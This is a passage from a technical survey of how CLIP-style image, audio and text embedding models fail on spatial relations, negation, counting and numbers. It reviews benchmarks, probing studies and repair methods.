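| Counts of the words in the caption | 33.2 | 37.2 |
| The edited word's own vector | 91.7 | 93.0 |

For colour, the end-of-text vector, which CLIP uses for its text embedding, was almost as informative as a simple count of the caption's words, but for spatial relations it was far worse. A nonlinear probe improved the result by only two points, and CLIP models with wider text encoders did no better. The near-perfect result for the edited word's own vector shows only that the encoder retains the identity of the word at that position, not that it represents what the relation connects.

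These results seem to conflict with the finding that linear probes can read the colour of each shape from CLIP's text embeddings with 100 percent accuracy. Caption length explains part of the difference. A five-sentence caption usually states several relations, and the probe's input doesn't mark which one was edited. Even word counts do poorly on this task. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the result for spatial relations rose from 6.6 to 48.7 points on the same split of the data. Word counts reached 93.8, so the text embedding still kept only about half of what they provide, compared with 98 percent for colour.

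Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Koishigarina and colleagues found that their text probes stayed above 80 percent as they added objects to the scene. Their probes had an easier task, since each always predicted the same attribute, such as the colour of the cube, from captions with a small vocabulary. Garg and Shani trained one probe to distinguish 16 relations among many different nouns, using about 1,200 captions. The two studies also tested different properties, and Garg and Shani agree that CLIP keeps colour words well.

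Garg and Shani also tested word order directly. They exchanged the two nouns in 1,280 single-sentence captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat", and trained a probe to tell the originals from the swapped versions. It was right 57.4 percent of the time. They treat this as an upper limit on how much word order the embedding records, because the original caption is usually also the more plausible one. But as with the composites, a probe could fail even if the embedding recorded the order perfectly, because word order alone doesn't show whether "chair near table" or "table near chair" was the original. A better test would train one probe per noun to detect whether that noun comes first.

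There is also evidence that the text embeddings of short captions register the relation. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that replacing "left" with "right" shifts the embedding in nearly the same direction whatever objects the caption names, so a linear probe should be able to read the relation from these embeddings. The shift is small, with cosine similarities of 0.972 to 0.996 between "left" and "right" captions in the public encoders they tested. It is also almost at right angles to the difference between the embeddings of the matching photographs.

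## Negation in image–text and audio–text models

Given the query "a street with no cars", CLIP tends to return streets with cars. Adding "no" to "a street with cars" reverses what the caption requires of the image but barely moves the text embedding, as with swapping "left" and "right". People seldom write captions about what a picture lacks, so in training data the word "cars" nearly always comes with a picture of cars, and an encoder can treat the word as a sign of cars wherever it occurs. Hard negatives that pair the caption with its negation would discourage this, but *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that even very large batches rarely contain both captions.

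### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples that draws on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. Its first task, retrieval, uses ordinary captions with an added statement that some object is absent, chosen from objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. On COCO photographs, CLIP ranked the right image among its top five for 54.8 percent of the original captions and 48.0 percent of the negated ones. The added statement is true of the right image, so an encoder that ignored it would have lost nothing. The drop is small partly because the rest of the caption usually identifies the photograph. On generated images in pairs that differed by one object, NegCLIP lost 23.0 points and CoN-CLIP, a model fine-tuned specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

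The second task is to choose the correct caption for an image from four options. The correct caption may state that an object is present, that one is absent, or both. The original CLIP chose correctly 39 percent of the time on COCO, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Neither larger CLIP models nor SigLIP improved on the baseline models. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports CLIP's accuracy separately for each form of correct caption, on COCO and on VOC2007, another photograph collection.

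| Right caption | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Only affirms ("includes a dog") | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Affirms and denies ("includes a dog but not a cat") | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Only denies ("does not include a cat") | 6.8% | 3.3% |

The last row is far below chance, as it would be if "not" had no effect on the score. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The right caption is "does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "does not include a dog". A score that depends only on the named objects will be higher for the wrong caption, because the dog is in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose captions that say a visible object is absent.

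Medical models had the same weakness. BioMedCLIP and CONCH, two image–text encoders trained on biomedical data, were less accurate at choosing whether or not an X-ray showed a condition than at choosing which of two conditions it showed. Accuracy was 15.8 points lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH.

### What the LLaVA comparison isolates

Alhamoud and colleagues also gave the multiple-choice questions to LLaVA, a chatbot that passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA did far better than the CLIP models, so CLIP's image encoder must preserve enough information about which objects are present to answer many of the questions.

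The comparison does not show that the text encoder is the only problem, because LLaVA differs from CLIP in several other ways. Vicuna learned from ordinary text, which contains plenty of negation. It receives a vector for each image patch instead of one pooled embedding. It also processes the picture and captions together, as a cross-encoder does, and received all four captions at once. A cleaner experiment would replace only the text encoder and keep the pooled image embedding and the similarity score.

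Models that use a language model to read the text can also fail on negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images and found that accuracy dropped substantially on negated questions. As model size increased, performance first got worse and then improved.

### Negated sounds

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, adapted both NegBench tasks to sound recordings. They tested seven versions of CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, as well as WAVE-7B, which is built on a multimodal language model but works as a dual encoder.

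On AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings, the share of searches that ranked the right clip first fell from 34.1 to 26.1 percent on average when the query also named an absent sound. In the multiple-choice task, the models chose the right caption 67 to 85 percent of the time when it mentioned only sounds that were present, but 0.2 to 1.1 percent of the time when it said a sound was absent. WAVE-7B, which has a language model on the text side, scored 0.9 percent on the latter, so the language model did not help as long as the answer was chosen by similarity score.

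Kuan and Lee then measured how far negation moves a text embedding. They wrote 1,000 queries of the form "P, with no Y", where P names two sounds and Y names a third. They compared each query with four other texts:

- the affirmative version, "P, with Y"
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a "swap", which replaces one of the two sounds in P
- an unrelated query.

Let $q$ be the embedding of the negated query, $t$ the embedding of a comparison text and $s$ their cosine similarity. The first ratio is

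$$\text{normalised affinity} = \frac{s(q, t_{\text{affirmative}}) - s(q, t_{\text{unrelated}})}{s(q, t_{\text{paraphrase}}) - s(q, t_{\text{unrelated}})}$$

The score is 0 if the affirmative version is no closer to the query than an unrelated text, and 1 if it is as close as a paraphrase. It averaged 1.07 for five CLAP models and 1.05 for WAVE-7B, so the affirmative version, which has the opposite meaning, was slightly closer to the query than the paraphrase was. Wording explains part of this, because the paraphrase reverses the order of the two sounds and changes "no" to "without", while the affirmative version only drops a word.

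The second ratio compares a change of polarity with a change of content:

$$\text{polarity/content} = \frac{1 - s(q, t_{\text{affirmative}})}{1 - s(q, t_{\text{swap}})}$$

Changing polarity moved the embedding 0.30 times as far as changing one sound in the CLAP models, and 0.12 times as far in WAVE-7B. Distance here is one minus the cosine similarity, which is proportional to the square of the straight-line distance between unit vectors. The straight-line ratios would be roughly 0.55 and 0.35.

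For each query, Kuan and Lee also made two audio clips that differed only in one overlaid sound, which was Y in one clip and a different sound of similar kind and loudness in the other. With the CLAP models, "P, with Y" scored 0.072 higher on the clip with Y than on the other clip. "P, with no Y" still scored 0.018 higher on the clip with Y, so adding "no" reduced the difference by three quarters but did not reverse it. For WAVE-7B, the difference fell only from 0.022 to 0.016.

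### Whether the embedding records negation

Kuan and Lee conclude that the models fail to encode the difference between a sound's presence and its absence. Their measurements are also consistent with embeddings that record negation but give it too little weight. Let $\Delta$ be the embedding of "a street with no cars" minus the embedding of "a street with cars", and let $u$ be an image embedding. With all embeddings scaled to length 1,

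$$s(u, \text{no cars}) = s(u, \text{cars}) + u^{\top}\Delta$$

In the following invented example, adding "no" changes both scores in the right direction, but the busy street still ranks first.

| Image | "A street with cars" | Change from adding "no" | "A street with no cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Empty street | 0.22 | +0.01 | 0.23 |

The CLAP results fit this pattern: "no" shifted the preference by −0.054, but a shift of more than −0.072 was needed. Some of that shift could have occurred because any extra word may weaken the influence of the others.

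*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured $\Delta$ directly in an image–text dual encoder by comparing "not X" with "X" for many concepts. The difference had a length of 0.31, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the two texts. Its direction was broadly similar across concepts, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. Ranking images by this difference alone gave the right order 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper concludes that the text embedding records negation and that the failure comes from how the score uses it.

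An earlier paper, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024), looked for negation inside CLIP's text encoder. It used causal tracing, which replaces the activations at one layer and word position with those from another input and measures the effect on the output. According to Sammani and colleagues, it found the strongest effect at the end-of-text marker. The study had only 490 examples, and CLIP was right on 66.9 percent of them. It could not explain why the same processing gave right answers in some cases and wrong ones in others.

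Sammani and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish 4,000 COCO captions from negated versions that a language model had written. The classifiers were at least 99 percent accurate for three CLIP models when they used the fourth-layer vector at the end-of-text marker. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the first or last ones. These results are strong evidence against the overlap between CLIP's affirmative and negated captions in a plot by Alhamoud and colleagues. Such a plot shows only the directions in which embeddings vary most, so it can easily hide a smaller difference.

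However, the classifiers only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, and a list of words such as "no" and "without" would probably do nearly as well. A search system also needs to know which object the caption negates. Kuan and Lee compared texts that name the same three sounds but negate different ones. In the CLAP models, these texts had a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 when a sound was changed. The embeddings differ, but Kuan and Lee did not train a probe to test whether the negated sound can be recovered from them. There is good evidence that embeddings contain unused information about whether a caption includes a negation, but much weaker evidence that they contain such information about what is negated.

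### Fine-tuning on negated captions

One kind of repair changes the encoder. CoN-CLIP trains on captions that falsely say an object in the picture is absent, and pushes them away from the image. NegationCLIP, from *Know No Better* (2025), trains on captions that correctly say something is absent, and pulls them towards the image. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) combines the two. When the negated caption is true, it pulls both that caption and the original towards the image while pushing the two captions apart. It updates only the first six layers of the text encoder and its final projection, because Xu found that the early layers learned negation better than the later ones.

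Xu compared the three models on two negation tests and on ordinary image search. In CC-Neg, the model must prefer a true caption to one that falsely denies an object. In NegRefCOCOg, it must match a truthful denial to the right one of two images. Guessing would score 50 percent on both. These are the results for the smallest CLIP model, in percent:

| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg | Ordinary COCO search |
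|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6 | 64.6 | 48.9 |

A model can score 99.7 percent on CC-Neg without understanding negation. The wrong caption always contains a negation added to the original, so a model can pass by giving a low score to any caption with a word like "no". CoN-CLIP seems to have learned something close to this. Alhamoud and colleagues found that its embeddings of negated captions collapse towards a single point, regardless of which object is negated. When Sammani and colleagues used negated queries to search for images with CoN-CLIP, it often returned unrelated ones.

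NegRefCOCOg is more informative but has only 440 items. Omni-NegCLIP answered 30 more of them correctly than CLIP did, and three more than NegationCLIP. None of the models lost accuracy on ordinary search. The large gains there may come from additional training on image–caption pairs and have little to do with negation. Xu did not include a model fine-tuned on ordinary captions, which would have helped test this.

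Alhamoud and colleagues did include that control. They started with about 10 million captioned web images, used an object detector to check that particular objects were absent, and then used a language model to add statements of their absence to the captions. A second dataset added multiple-choice questions, with three wrong captions for each image. The table shows the results for CLIP on COCO. Both search columns show the percentage of queries that returned the right image in the top five.

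| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary search | Negated search | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Two thirds of the gain in negated search came from fine-tuning on these images with ordinary captions. The negated captions added another 3.3 points with almost no loss in ordinary search. The multiple-choice training gave the best score on multiple-choice questions but cancelled most of the gains in search. On videos, it lowered ordinary search from 50.6 to 46.9 percent, below the original CLIP's score.

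Sammani and colleagues also question the search test because it counts only one image as correct, though many may satisfy a negated query. They instead had a multimodal language model check first that the top result matched the rest of the query and then that it did not contain the excluded object. CLIP's top result passed both checks 40.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned model and 53.1 percent for NegCLIP.

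NegCLIP's advantage almost disappears among results that passed the first check. The forbidden object was absent from 85 percent of these results for CLIP, 86 percent for NegCLIP and 88 percent for the model fine-tuned on negation. NegCLIP was better at finding relevant images, and most of those lacked the forbidden object anyway.

### Repairs that leave the encoder frozen

Other methods keep CLIP's weights and change the query or the score. The simplest is to subtract the embedding of the negated concept from that of the query. Kuan and Lee tried this with a strength of 0.2, which ranks recordings by

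$$s(\text{query}, a) - 0.2\, s(\text{negated sound}, a)$$

where $a$ is a recording. WAVE-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on AudioCaps rose from 43.5 to 54.5 percent, but the other models gained at most 3.5 points. The share of negated searches with the right clip in the top five rose by only 1.2 points on average. Stronger subtraction removes useful parts of the query as well. At a strength of 1, this share fell from 60.3 to 36.8 percent for one CLAP model. The method also needs to be told which sound the query denies.

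Sammani and colleagues used the weights of their negation classifiers to shift the text representation at every layer of the encoder. If $h$ is the vector at the end-of-text marker and $w$ is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, w$$

with $\alpha = 0.13$. On 900 short negated queries over 25,000 images, the share of top results that passed both checks rose from 44.9 to 54.3 percent. Alhamoud and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 53.1. When two smaller language models did the judging, the fine-tuned model came out slightly ahead. On a set of unusual scenes, such as a giraffe indoors, the shift raised the share of correct top results from 60 to 80 percent, but with ten queries that is a difference of two.

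It is unclear why the shift works. It doesn't depend on which object the query negates, so the later layers would have to combine it with the query's words. The shift might also favour emptier pictures, and the main test does not rule this out. Sammani and colleagues did not report its effect on ordinary queries, though a system could apply it only when a query contains a negation.

*What CLIP Knows but Cannot Say* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle layers in another way. According to Pokhrel and colleagues, its method, PeakPatch, feeds the encoder's intermediate representations to a small network that corrects the final similarity score.

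Pokhrel and colleagues' own method avoids asking CLIP to process negation at all. A small text model splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". CLIP then scores the image against each part. Let $A$ be the similarity to the kitchen, $e$ the similarity to "a photo of a toaster", and $c$ a reference value that separates images likely to contain the object from those that are not. The corrected score is

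$$A + 0.3\,g\,(c - e)$$

where $g$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with $A$, so that the correction matters most for images that look like kitchens. If the query is only "no toaster", the score is $2c - e$, which falls as the evidence for a toaster rises.

With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, PeakPatch raised multiple-choice accuracy from 24.8 to 82.4 percent on COCO and from 27.6 to 93.0 percent on VOC2007. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), which adds a dimension to the image embedding that penalises the negated concept, was 2.9 and 0.9 points behind. With OpenAI's original CLIP, PeakPatch trailed *Know-Thy-Not* by 4.4 and 26.0 points. PeakPatch does not change the text of queries without a negation, so ordinary search should change little if the text model recognises those queries correctly.

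These gains show that CLIP can detect most of the denied objects when the query names them affirmatively. The multiple-choice version also embeds 13 smaller crops of each image, so the gains do not show that one stored embedding per image is enough. It also compares the objects named in the competing captions. A search query has no such captions, but Pokhrel and colleagues report that search improved without them. The matcher recognises the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, which suits these tests. But the method relies on evidence that an object is present, which is of little use for a query such as "a skier not looking at the camera", where the skier should be in the picture.

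## Counts and quantities

An encoder can usually match a photograph of three dogs to the caption "three dogs" by using "dogs" alone, so the number helps only if the batch contains pictures of dogs with other counts. A count between two and ten also carries little information, at most 3.2 bits. By the earlier calculation for CLIP's batch size, an encoder that records 20 bits of object content has a loss of about 0.02, so learning to count could lower the loss by at most about 0.02.

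Captions that state a count are rare too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found counting words in 8.8 percent of LAION-2B captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 1.7 percent of captions give the number of objects visible in the picture. At that rate, a batch of 32,768 has about 560 such captions. If one in a hundred of these is about dogs, the batch has five or six captions that count dogs, and several probably give the number as two, because small numbers are more common.

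### The counting loss

Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, changed both the captions and the loss. They selected web captions that contained a number word from "two" to "ten", ran an object detector on each image, and kept a pair only if the number in the caption matched the count of the most frequently detected object. This removed captions where the number was a date, age or measurement. The final set had about 37,000 images for each number from two to six, but only about 1,500 for ten.

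For each of these images, a program replaced the number in the caption with a random wrong one, turning "five dogs" into "eight dogs", for example. If $s^+$ is the image's similarity to the true caption and $s^-$ its similarity to the altered one, the counting loss is

$$L_{\text{count}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}}$$

The captions differ only in the number word, so the model can lower this loss only by using the number. The formula also has no temperature. If the embeddings have length 1 and the true caption's similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than the wrong caption's, the wrong caption still gets 47.5 percent of the softmax probability. The gradient that separates the two captions therefore barely shrinks as the model improves. Paiss and colleagues added this loss to CLIP's ordinary loss and fine-tuned on batches in which one example in 32 came from the counting set.

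They also built a test, CountBench, from 540 web images, 60 for each number from two to ten. The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption that differ only in the number, so guessing would score 11 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for CLIP and for BASIC, another dual encoder.

| Fine-tuning | CLIP | BASIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary web data | 32.9 | 22.8 |
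| Web data and filtered counting captions, no counting loss | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Counting loss, captions with any number word | 49.8 | 28.7 |
| Counting loss and filtered captions | 75.9 | 69.0 |

For CLIP, the filtered captions alone raised counting accuracy by 11 points over fine-tuning on ordinary web data, and the counting loss on unfiltered captions raised it by 17. Using both raised it by 43. The loss seems to need captions with correct counts, which help much less without a loss that trains the model on the number. With both, accuracy on ImageNet was 64.1 percent, about a point below the model fine-tuned on ordinary web data.

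CountBench probably overstates how well the fine-tuned model counts. The same kind of filter selected its images, so they show objects that a detector can easily separate. Many of the images with high counts are simple, flat collections of objects, such as icons. Paiss and colleagues report that the model can miscount objects arranged in a grid typical of a different number, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise common layouts.

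The method also needs a lot of data. *CountCLIP* (2024) tried it with 2,000 counting images and batches of five. Accuracy started at 27.5 percent and never exceeded 28.9, even with modified versions of the loss.

Training on harder batches can improve counting without altering the captions. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in stages, its score on the "quantity and count" part of MMVP rose from 6.7 to 40 percent at one stage, but the combined embedding from all stages scored only 13.3 percent. These scores correspond to one, six and two right answers out of 15.

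### Counting simple shapes

Later tests used artificial images to rule out clues from the scene. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, placed one to nine identical shapes on a black background. A large CLIP model picked the right number 20.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 26.9 percent for stars but 6.7 percent for triangles.

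CoCa, a dual encoder that also learned to write captions, scored 48.2 percent. Captioning may not explain the difference, because CoCa also trained on different data and had extra training on COCO. Its accuracy at counting large magenta circles fell from 58.7 percent when they were alone to 9.5 percent when the picture also contained nine other shapes, as one would expect if its score depended on how full the picture was.

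Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, tested a smaller CLIP model on 10,800 images containing 1 to 100 objects. The model chose the correct number from twelve options 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. Resolution may explain part of this result. Most of the images contained objects about 50 pixels wide on a 1,024-pixel canvas. When the image is reduced to the model's input size of 224 pixels, such an object is about 11 pixels wide, a third of the width of one patch.

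Both studies used 2021 versions of CLIP, so they don't show how well newer dual encoders such as SigLIP 2 count. SigLIP 2 scored below chance on Delisle and Perona's edited scenes, but only some of those edits change a count, and the score covers all of them. The best models that generate text can count well. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number for every picture of fewer than 60 dots, although six of the eight models scored between 36 and 66 percent.

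### Whether the embedding contains the count

A probe can sometimes read a count from an embedding even though the encoder has not counted anything. Suppose an image has $P$ patches. Dogs fill $n$ of them, each with the vector $d$, and the other patches have the background vector $b$. The average is

$$\frac{n\,d + (P-n)\,b}{P} = b + \frac{n}{P}(d-b)$$

A linear probe can recover $n$ from this average, but $n$ is the number of patches that dogs cover, not the number of dogs. Three small dogs that cover four patches each give the same average as one large dog that covers twelve. A probe for number therefore has to be tested on images in which the total area of the objects does not predict how many there are.

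Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the layers of seven models, including CLIP. They report that the number of objects was readable by the end of the image encoder in both strong and weak models. But they trained the probes on images with dots of constant size, so the total dot area rose with the number of dots. They had also made images with a fixed total dot area, which would have given a stricter test.

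Alghisi and colleagues probed the image encoders of five generative models, using the average of the patch vectors, and usually found enough information to count up to nine. For PaliGemma 2, however, the probe was right only 51 percent of the time. A probe reached 99 percent after the model's language layers had processed the same patch vectors. The encoder had therefore kept the information, but a linear probe on the average could not extract it.

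*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of area. The researchers trained a small generative model to count black stones on a Go board that also held a varying number of white stones. They then ran a probe on each patch vector to detect black stones and added up the detections. The total was right for up to 120 stones, although neither the model nor the probe had trained on more than 49. This shows that the patch vectors record each stone separately, but not that any single vector contains the total, because the researchers did the adding.

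None of these studies tests whether CLIP's final embedding encodes the number of objects independently of area. The evidence that the embedding contains count information that goes unused is therefore much weaker than the corresponding evidence for colour binding.

### Numbers in text

Text embeddings face a related problem, since "Market share grew by 2%" and "market share grew by 20%" share nearly all their words but describe very different events. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text-embedding models on 1,000 artificial questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gave an investor a 20 percent stake and the wrong one a 5 percent stake. A model passed if the question's embedding was more similar to that of the right answer than to that of the wrong one, so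 guessing would score 50 percent.

Accuracy averaged 54 percent over all models and number formats. The table shows six of the 18 formats. MPNet is a small encoder, and the other two models named are built on large language models.

| Format | Average of 13 models | MPNet | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 61.6 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| 8% | 59.7 | 53.8 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
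| 8 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| 8.67 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| 3,035 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 49.7 |
| 3035 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 49.1 |

Models built on large language models averaged 56 percent accuracy, and smaller encoders averaged 51. Further training on financial text did not clearly help. Accuracy was lower for numbers with more significant digits. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models split long numbers into pieces, so that "1,100" becomes "1", a comma and "100". Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly.

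These scores are low for a test on which a model could score 100 percent without using the threshold. The right answer is always the larger of the two numbers when the question is about a value above the threshold, and the smaller when it is about a value below. A model would only need to favour larger numbers for "above" and smaller ones for "below". A model that always favoured the larger number would score exactly 50 percent, since half the questions are of each kind. Deng and colleagues found higher accuracy on "above" questions, so some of the models may tend to favour larger numbers.

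Embeddings also distinguish numbers less well when the numbers appear inside a sentence. Deng and colleagues embedded 1,000 sentences about a shareholder, differing only in the size of the holding. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, while the numbers alone were easier to tell apart. Most models also did better when the question was simply "Which number is above 200?"

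Deng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the number from an answer's embedding and concluded that small encoders make numbers easier to read than large ones do. Their measure points the other way. They report adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of inputs $p$ given $m$ test examples:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{m-1}{m-p-1}$$

All their values exceed 1, which can happen only when $p$ is so large relative to the test set that the denominator is negative. A higher value then means a worse fit. With 300 test answers (30 percent of 1,000), their figure of 1.01 for several models with 4,096 dimensions corresponds to an ordinary $R^2$ of roughly 0.9. These embeddings may therefore contain much more information about the number than the similarity score uses. Some of this information could come from the sentence's topic, because price–earnings ratios and shareholdings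 tend to differ in size.

### Estimating, reading and comparing

"Counting" can refer to three different abilities, and a model may have one without the others. One is estimating how many objects an image contains. People can judge the number of objects at a glance almost without error up to four, but beyond that, the error of a quick estimate grows in proportion to the number. The four strongest generative models tested by Fu and colleagues showed a similar decline. They were right 95 percent of the time for one to four objects, 86 percent for five to 20 and 52 percent for larger numbers, and they tended to underestimate numbers above 50. An encoder could estimate well enough to tell ten birds from a hundred but not ten from eleven.

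Reading a numeral is a separate skill from counting. When Paiss and colleagues searched for "nine hearts" with the original CLIP, it returned a picture of eleven hearts with the numeral 9 printed on it. Web captions often repeat the words printed in an image, so ordinary contrastive training rewards reading much more than counting.

To compare magnitudes, a model must represent that nine is more than seven. Pang and colleagues found that their model never named the right number for boards with 50 to 99 stones. Yet more than 70 percent of the time, it correctly judged whether a board and a string of text contained equal numbers of items, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the financial questions, by contrast, the numerals are already in the text, but the models still mostly fail to compare them.

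CLIP's text encoder seems to order numbers only loosely. Fu and colleagues embedded the sentence "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 100 and ranked the results along the direction in which they varied most. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.61 for CLIP and 0.92 on average for the language models inside the four strongest systems. The counting loss does little to teach this order. *Text-promptable Object Counting via Quantity Awareness Enhancement* (2025) criticizes the loss for treating every wrong number alike, so that for a picture of three dogs, "four dogs" is as wrong as "ten dogs".

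## Text search with negated and combined conditions

Text-embedding models handle negation poorly, much as CLIP does, although ordinary writing contains far more negation than captions do. Their training does little to reward learning it. Searches that combine several conditions can also fail because a single vector may be unable to express every set of results the queries require.

### What search training rewards

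In search training, most of a query's negatives are the answers to other queries in the batch. Developers also add *mined negatives*, such as those Karpukhin and colleagues used. These are passages that a keyword search or an earlier version of the encoder ranks highly but that do not answer the query.

If the query is "how long do cooked beans keep?" and the rest of the batch is about tax returns and volcanoes, the word "beans" is enough to find the answer. A mined negative might explain how to soak dried beans, so the encoder also has to record that the query is about storage. Neither kind of negative requires it to distinguish "cooked beans keep for a week" from "cooked beans do not keep for a week", because a collection seldom contains the same passage with one claim reversed. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) also point out in *NevIR* that MS MARCO, a widely used set of web queries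 and passages, contains little negation.

### Two passages and two queries

The NevIR benchmark has 2,556 pairs of passages that differ only in a negation or a similar reversal. In one pair, the first passage says stainless steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says it replaced nickel there too. For each passage, annotators wrote one query that the other passage could not answer. They could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, which makes keyword matching nearly useless.

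A model passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so random ranking passes 25 percent of the time. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the passages' embeddings and $q_1$ and $q_2$ those of the matching queries, a dual encoder passes when

$$q_1^{\top}(d_1-d_2) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q_2^{\top}(d_1-d_2) < 0$$

The two queries are usually worded alike, so their embeddings are similar and both products tend to have the same sign. The model then ranks the same passage first for both queries and fails. A model can therefore score far below 25 percent, and Weller and colleagues found that nearly all systems behaved this way.

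*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and added newer models, including language models that read the query and both passages together and output a ranking. The table gives the best score for each type of model, in percent.

| Type of model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword-based, including neural versions | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Dual encoder | 11.1 | 39.0 |
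| One vector per token (ColBERT) | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6 | 65.2 |
| Language model as reranker | not tested | 77.3 |

Most cross-encoders in 2023 were only slightly better than random. In 2025 every dual encoder except the best one, GritLM, still scored below 25 percent. The best reranker, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 77.3 percent, but newer language models have long since overtaken it, so that score is not the current limit. People scored 100 percent, but only three annotators were tested, on ten pairs each.

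A single vector can represent the distinction that NevIR tests. For example, two passages could have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first number represents the topic and the second the negation. A query with the same embedding as its matching passage would score 1.0 against that passage and 0.28 against the other. Failure on an individual pair therefore comes from training. Fine-tuning on NevIR's training pairs supports this, raising one dual encoder's accuracy from 11.1 to 50.1 percent.

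The fine-tuning that produced that gain made the model much worse on MS MARCO. Its mean reciprocal rank there, which is 1 if the right passage always comes first, was only 0.06. A checkpoint chosen for both tasks scored 0.20 on MS MARCO and 48.9 percent on NevIR.

The gain also did not carry over to ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned four types of model, and only the cross-encoder improved on one benchmark after training on the other. Only cross-encoders and language-model rerankers did reasonably well on both.

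### Newer results on negation

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 documents. When the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited version 58 percent of the time, and a small Jina model did so 56 percent of the time. The median difference in similarity was at most 0.01. They conclude that the models cannot reliably tell the versions apart.

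The scores barely change when the claim is reversed, but the test does not show that the rankings are wrong. Its queries describe topics without specifying either version of the claim, so nearly equal scores may be appropriate. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored the original higher 84 percent of the time. It cannot process negation, so the edits probably removed words that had matched the query.

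*NSFL* (2026) reports a sign that embeddings contain some unused information about negation. For a negated query $q_2$ with an affirmative counterpart $q_1$, it replaces the similarity $s(q_2,d)$ with

$$2\,s(q_2,d) - s(q_1,d)$$

which exaggerates whatever change the negation made to the score. This improved paired accuracy on NevIR by 19 to 25 percent. Some of that gain could come from exaggerating random differences between the two queries, and a search system would need to construct the affirmative query itself.

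Exclusions create a related problem, because naming the unwanted thing in a query helps retrieve documents about it. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) extract the excluded part of the query and subtract its similarity to each document from that document's score, much as Kuan and Lee did for sounds. On ExcluIR, this reduced the number of unwanted documents for four embedding models, but increasing the penalty further also lost relevant ones.

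Before fine-tuning a language encoder on NevIR, Tan and Blanco (2026, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*) trained it to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. Accuracy rose from 73.8 to 77.4 percent, with each query counted separately so that guessing scores 50 percent.

### How many sets of results one vector allows

We can distinguish a failure of training from a limit on what vectors can express by checking whether any placement of the vectors would give the right rankings. Two-dimensional embeddings are enough to rank a NevIR pair correctly, but they are not enough for some sets of queries, whatever loss function is used in training.

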